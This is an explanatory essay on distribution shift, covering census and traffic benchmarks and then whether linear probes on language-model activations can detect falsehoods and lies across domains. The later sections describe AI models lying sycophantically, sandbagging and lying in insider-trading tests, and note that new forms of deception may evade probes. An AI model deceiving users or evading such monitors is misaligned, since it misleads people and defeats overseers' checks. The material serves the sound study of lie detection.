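A photograph usually shows everything a person needs to label it, but a row in a census table leaves out much of what determines someone's income. If the missing facts differ between two places, identical rows can have different labels. The covariate shift assumption then fails, and there may be no single rule that fits both places. Text is more like a photograph in this respect. Language model researchers ask whether one linear rule, applied to the numbers a model computes when processing a statement, can separate true from false statements on every subject.

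### Splitting a drop in accuracy

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, describe a model that predicts employment from census records. Trained on records from West Virginia, it was 70 per cent accurate there and 61 per cent accurate in Maryland. Their method splits such a drop into a part due to different inputs and a part due to different labels for the same inputs, often called concept shift.

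Labels are only comparable at inputs that occur in both domains. The method therefore uses a shared distribution, which gives an input x a probability proportional to

p_S(x) p_T(x) / [ p_S(x) + p_T(x) ]

For example, suppose group A makes up 80 per cent of the source and 20 per cent of the target, and group B makes up the rest of each. The formula gives both groups the same weight, so the shared distribution is half A and half B. Suppose also that the model errs on 10 per cent of A and 30 per cent of B in the source, and on 20 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B in the target.

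| Inputs | Labels | Error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 14% | – |
| Shared | Source | 20% | 6 points, from inputs |
| Shared | Target | 30% | 10 points, from labels |
| Target | Target | 36% | 6 points, from inputs |

Changed labels account for 10 of the 22 points. The calculation needs some target labels and some overlap between the two domains' inputs. On the number line, the domains share no inputs, so there is no shared distribution.

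### The WhyShift benchmark

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this method to five tabular datasets and published the results as a benchmark called WhyShift. Three datasets come from the US census and two from traffic records. Each natural setting has one source and several targets, which are other states, cities or years. There are 169 source-target pairs in all. In an artificial setting, the training data come mostly from younger Californians and the test data mostly from older ones.

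The table shows one pair from each setting, chosen to cover a wide range of shifts. The drops are for XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees. The last column shows how well a straight line fits the source and target accuracies of 22 algorithms, each with 200 configurations. A value of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Prediction task | Source and target | Drop in accuracy | Share from changed labels | Fit of line (R²) |
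|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of $50,000 or more | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York City, Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe accident | California, Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
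| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 and 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income of $50,000 or more | Younger and older Californians | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

Source accuracy predicts target accuracy well only in the last two rows, where changed inputs cause most of the drop. The accuracy-on-the-line pattern from the previous section is therefore much weaker when the labels change.

Liu and colleagues report that, among pairs with a drop above 8 points, changed labels caused more than half of the drop in 87.2 per cent of cases, though their introduction gives 80 per cent. They describe all 169 pairs as having drops this large, but the New York pair in the table does not, and 87.2 per cent of 169 is not a whole number. The figure probably describes a smaller group, such as 47 pairs, of which 41 would be 87.2 per cent. Because it covers only large drops, it doesn't mean that 87 per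 cent of moves between states change the labels much.

They also examined demographic comparisons that researchers already used as benchmarks, such as training on white men and testing on non-white women. A model trained on the source made only slightly more errors on the target than the best model trained on the target, so one rule was nearly the best for both groups. Testing only on these benchmarks would have made the assumption look much more plausible.

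### A variable missing from the table

Liu and colleagues suspect that labels change so often in tabular data because variables are missing. A small example shows how much harm one missing variable can do. Suppose a table records only whether a person owns a car, and the label is 1 if they get to work within 30 minutes. People who live away from a railway station arrive in time only if they own a car. Next to a station, people without a car take a fast train and arrive in time, while car owners get stuck in traffic and arrive late. In both the source town and the target town, half of the people near a station own a car, and so do half of those who live away from one. In the source town, 90 per cent of people live away from a station, but in the target town only 10 per cent do.

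A car owner therefore has the label 1 with probability 0.9 in the source and 0.1 in the target. Predicting 1 for car owners is wrong for 10 per cent of them in the source and 90 per cent in the target, and predicting 0 reverses these rates. The same is true of people without a car. Any rule's source and target errors add up to 1, so λ is 1 for every hypothesis class, however rich.

The critic bound does not reveal the high target error, because the inputs have the same distribution in both towns. For the best source rule, which predicts 1 only for car owners, the bound is 10 per cent, while the true target error is 90 per cent.

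Less extreme targets show why a drop caused by changed labels need not mean that the domains conflict:

| Share of target living away from a station | Drop in accuracy of best source rule | λ | Extra error from sharing one rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 points | 0.2 | 0 |
| 60% | 30 points | 0.5 | 0 |
| 40% | 50 points | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 80 points | 1 | 0.8 |

Changed labels cause the whole drop in each of the last three rows. In the second row, predicting 1 for car owners is still the best rule for both towns, but labels in the target town are harder to predict from car ownership alone. WhyShift's percentages do not distinguish that row from the last one. A classifier trained on records from both domains would help distinguish them.

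Adding a column for living next to a station makes one rule perfect in both towns again. The rule predicts 1 when exactly one of the two facts, car or station, is true. A two-level decision tree can express this rule, so λ is 0 for such trees. A linear rule can get at most three of the four combinations right. Each combination has probability 0.05 in one town and 0.45 in the other, so missing one gives linear rules a λ of 0.05 + 0.45 = 1/2.

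The source must also contain enough people living next to a station for a tree to learn the rule. Here the rarest combinations are nine times as common in the target as in the source, so by the weight-ratio bound in the third section, a tree with 0.5 per cent source error has at most 4.5 per cent target error. If nobody in the source lived next to a station, the new column would still make λ equal to 0, but a tree could not learn from the source labels how to use it.

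Liu and colleagues found a real variable of this kind. They analysed labelled records from California and Puerto Rico, which pointed them to college-educated people in business, legal and educational jobs. They guessed that language mattered in these jobs and added English proficiency from the original census survey. XGBoost's drop in accuracy then shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points, while its accuracy in California stayed at about 81.5 per cent. The sum of its error rates in the two places, an upper limit on λ for this type of model, fell from about 0.47 to 0.39. Most of the remaining 0.39 need not come from conflict between the two places, because the California error alone contributes about 0.19.

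Adding the same column did not significantly improve results in South Dakota. A variable helps only if it explains why that target differs from the source, and the analysis used to identify this variable required target labels.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, offer wider evidence for recording more variables. XGBoost averaged 77.0 per cent accuracy on shifted data when it used every available column, and 69.9 per cent when it used only the columns that most clearly cause the outcome. A column that doesn't cause the outcome can still help if it carries information about a hidden variable that does. But Reddy and colleagues argue that no finite set of columns can remove all the ambiguity from hidden variables, and recommend learning separate relationships for different environments. Rules that may depend on the environment can easily have low joint error,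 as the example of the two hospital scanners showed, but this gives little information about an environment with no labels.

### Changed definitions, practices and times

The label's definition can also differ between domains. Reddy and colleagues mention food stamps, for which US states have different eligibility rules. Suppose, for simplicity, that eligibility depends only on monthly income, with a limit of $1,500 in the source and $2,000 in the target. Households between the limits are then eligible only in the target. If they make up 8 per cent of the source and 12 per cent of the target, the rule "below $2,000" misclassifies 8 per cent of the source and none of the target, so λ is at most 0.08. Moving the limit creates conflict only between its old and new positions, which is much milder than the reversal in the commuting example. Recording each state's limit as a column removes the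 conflict, because "income below the limit" is a linear rule that fits both states.

In medicine, *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) points out that revised treatment protocols can change outcomes for patients with the same recorded features. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) adds two other causes, differences in standards of care between centres and unrecorded factors such as genomic alterations. A change in coding practice can also change recorded outcomes without any change in the patients, for example if a hospital starts to record mild cases under the code for a disease.

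Both inputs and labels can change over time. A fixed threshold of $50,000 a year becomes easier to reach as wages rise, so a person with the same occupation and working hours may have a different label ten years later. But in WhyShift's New York pair, the shift over seven years was mostly in the inputs. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, report that neural networks for tabular data often perform worse over time, and attribute part of the decline to how developers split the data between training and validation. Better training might reverse that part of the decline without any new variable.

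### Later studies of tabular data

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; revised August 2025) extends the WhyShift study to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Changed labels were still the most common type of shift, and algorithms designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) covers 7,650 source-target pairs and also attributes the natural differences between places mainly to changed labels. Its pairs all come from the same three census tasks that WhyShift uses, so they strengthen the finding for US census data but don't extend it to medicine or finance.

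Tabular foundation models are networks trained on very large collections of tables, many of them synthetic. Given a labelled table, they can predict the labels of new rows without further training. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compares one such model, TabPFN v2, with XGBoost on nine datasets. Both were less accurate on the datasets with changed labels than on those with changed inputs, and XGBoost was more accurate than TabPFN v2 on both kinds. The two groups of datasets contain different prediction tasks, so some of the accuracy gap between them may be due to task difficulty.

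Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine models on three datasets from TableShift, a benchmark of 15 tasks with two possible labels each. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Their abstract reports that every model did worse on the target, by between 0.003 and 0.060, but their detailed results include a few models that did slightly better. One dataset has only 278 source test records, too few to measure such small differences precisely. The results show that these models can do worse under distribution shift, but because the study does not separate changes in the inputs from changes in the labels, it cannot establish whether a single rule would have fit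 both domains.

A foundation model cannot supply a variable that the table omits. In the commuting example, λ is 1 for any model given only car ownership. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of TabPFN trained on synthetic data that change over time. Across 14 datasets, it performed on average 1.4 percentage points worse on shifted data than the standard model, and every shift that had been harmful remained so.

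Their own contribution is an alarm that needs no target labels. It briefly retrains the model's final part to predict known source labels correctly while disagreeing with its original predictions on a new batch. If the model can do both easily, its final loss on the source labels is unusually low and the alarm goes off. The developer first runs the procedure K times on source batches to determine what counts as unusually low. If the settings are fixed in advance, the chance of a false alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1), where α is the chosen level.

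Under this guarantee, a false alarm is any alarm raised when the inputs have the same distribution as before, so the method can detect changed labels only if the inputs change as well. In the commuting example, with α at 5 per cent and K at 99, the alarm would go off in at most 6 per cent of cases, even though accuracy had fallen from 90 to 10 per cent.

### Truth probes in language models

A language model represents each token (a word or part of one) at every layer as a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a linear classifier trained on these activations, for example to separate true statements from false ones. If one such probe worked for all subjects and formats, people could use it to detect falsehoods they could not check themselves. In this setting, a domain is a collection of statements or answers, and the class H consists of linear rules on one layer's activations.

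*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on predicting truthfulness from a language model's activations. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small non-linear networks to do this, and Marks and Tegmark found that linear probes could do it. In 2024, Levinstein and Herrmann reported that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones.

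*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that this failure depends on the layer. Probes trained on simple facts classified them almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards, but on negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they consistently mistook true statements for false ones and vice versa. Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers worked on both forms.

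One possible explanation has the same structure as the commuting example. Suppose an early layer represents only whether two things belong together, such as Paris and France, and whether the sentence contains "not". A statement is true when exactly one of these conditions holds, so λ for linear rules on affirmative and negated statements is again 1/2. If a later layer represents truth itself, one linear rule fits both forms. The reversed scores alone do not prove this explanation. Training a probe on both forms at an early layer would test it. If that probe succeeded, a shared rule existed at that layer, but the affirmative examples alone were not enough to identify it.

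According to Ying and colleagues, Bürger and colleagues explained the negation failures with a two-dimensional truth subspace. One direction in such a subspace can keep its meaning under negation while another reverses, and affirmative statements alone are not enough to tell them apart. Results also vary by model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes that every language model has a consistent truth direction, and finds that truth directions are more consistent under negation in more capable models.

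### One training dataset or many

Ying and colleagues compared probes each trained on a single domain with a probe trained on all their domains. The probes for their main model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, were logistic regressions on activations from layer 33. Five domains contain statements that are true or false by definition, as empirical facts, by logic, in fiction or as moral judgements. Three contain the model's own answers from earlier tests of insider trading, deliberate underperformance and lying in a role.

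The last two domains were new. For sycophantic lies, the model first answered science questions, then received each question again with a profile of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. Switching to the user's answer counted as a lie. In the expectation-inverted domain, the model was prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expected false statements, so a true statement counted as the lie.

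| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One domain | New examples from the same domain | above 0.95 |
| One of the five kinds of statement | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | about 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five kinds of statement | about 0.28 |
| All domains | New examples from each domain | similar to the best single-domain probes |

Probes trained on one of the five kinds of statement transferred well to the other four and to some of the three earlier tests. The last row shows that a shared direction exists, so their failure on the new domains arose because training on one kind of statement had not identified it.

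AUROC is still weaker evidence than low joint error. Suppose a probe gives honest answers scores of 1 to 2 and lies 3 to 4 in one domain, but 5 to 6 and 7 to 8 in another. The AUROC is 1 in both, but any single threshold misclassifies at least half of one domain. Ying and colleagues also report that the first direction they found by training on all domains has an accuracy ranging from 85 per cent on logical statements to 100 per cent on insider trading. If they used the same threshold for both domains, λ for the pair would be at most 0.15.

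The probe trained on all domains had seen labels from every test domain, so its success does not show that it would work on a new kind of lie. Suppose that in one domain, feature a is 1 for true statements and -1 for false ones, while feature b is always 0. In a second domain, b tracks truth in the same way and a is always 0. The rule "a + b is above 0" is perfect in both, so λ is 0. But a probe trained only on the first domain learns to use only a, and does no better than guessing in the second. In a third domain, where truth changes only feature c, the combined rule also fails. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be sums of narrower ones like this, and warn that new kinds of deception may evade even broadly trained probes.

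A test of transfer must leave whole domains out of training. Ying and colleagues report that Liu, Chen and colleagues ran such tests in 2024. Probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25 per cent of their accuracy on other tasks, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets performed robustly on new tasks. This is better evidence for a rule that can be identified from data, though a new task in a collection of factual datasets may be much closer to the training data than sycophancy is.

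Ying and colleagues trained a probe on each domain and found that the similarity between two probes predicts almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) how well one transfers to the other's domain. Their similarity measure is in effect the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data. The probe trained on the target is nearly always right there, so a probe that gives similar scores must also do well. This explains the transfer results, but a developer without target labels can't train the target probe and so can't make the prediction.

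Transfer also depends on the language model's training. Before instruction tuning, probes trained on factual, logical, fictional and definitional statements in the 70-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Chat training therefore made the shared rule harder to find from such statements but did not remove the rule, because the probe trained on all domains still worked on the chat model.

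### Transfer for the wrong reason

A probe can also transfer well for the wrong reason. *Rift* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 12 facts each from geography, science and history. A probe trained on honest and false answers in one subject had an AUROC of 1.0 on the other two. But every prompt for a lie began by inviting the model to play a fiction game, while every honest prompt was a short, direct question, so the probe may have learned to recognise the game. A good shared rule does exist for these three domains, but it may fail on any lie told without that prompt. *Rift* proposes a stricter test that trains the probe on one format of deception and tests it on another.

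Training data seem to matter more than the type of classifier. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes and identifies the composition of their training data as the biggest difference between them. One was trained on simple affirmative and negated statements about cities and translations. Another was trained on 129,776 truthful and dishonest responses, arranged in pairs that shared the same instructions and question. This pairing prevents a probe from using the prompt as a clue, which was the weakness in *Rift*.

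*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains probes on small sets of true and false facts and tests them on ten datasets of deceptive answers. It compares the single probe that does best on average with the best probe for each dataset. Choosing the best probe for a dataset requires that dataset's labels, so a developer choosing a probe for a new, unlabelled dataset may get lower accuracy. Even if separate probes did much better, a shared probe might still work, because none of the candidates was trained on all ten datasets.

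Restricting the class of rules can make it easier to learn a better one from the training data. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) finds the directions in which a model's activations vary most between personas, such as harmless and harmful characters. Probes limited to these directions transferred better between datasets than probes on the full activations.

### Which failures rule out a shared rule?

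Poor transfer alone does not rule out a shared rule. Ying and colleagues report that both Orgad and colleagues and Azizian and colleagues found truth directions for different tasks to be nearly at right angles. The example with features a and b shows that λ can still be 0 in such cases. None of the probe failures above comes from the previous section's more direct test, which trains on both domains together. The joint probe succeeded on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies.

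For tabular data, the label frequencies at each recorded input limit how well one rule can fit two places, whatever class the rule comes from. If the more common label for the same row differs between the places, one rule must do worse on that row than two separate rules would, and only new columns can help. WhyShift shows that label frequencies often change, but its percentages do not show how often the more common label changes. For Puerto Rico, adding a column for English proficiency removed most of the drop in performance, which suggests that the original columns were a large part of the problem.

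Label definitions can also differ between datasets used to study language models. If a model makes a true statement after an instruction to be dishonest, one dataset might label it true and another might label it a lie, because it defies the user's expectation. The text and the activations are the same in both. To flag falsehoods in the first dataset and lies in the second, a probe would have to give opposite answers for identical activations. Its error rates on such statements in the two datasets would therefore add up to 1, whatever layer, model or classifier the developer chose.
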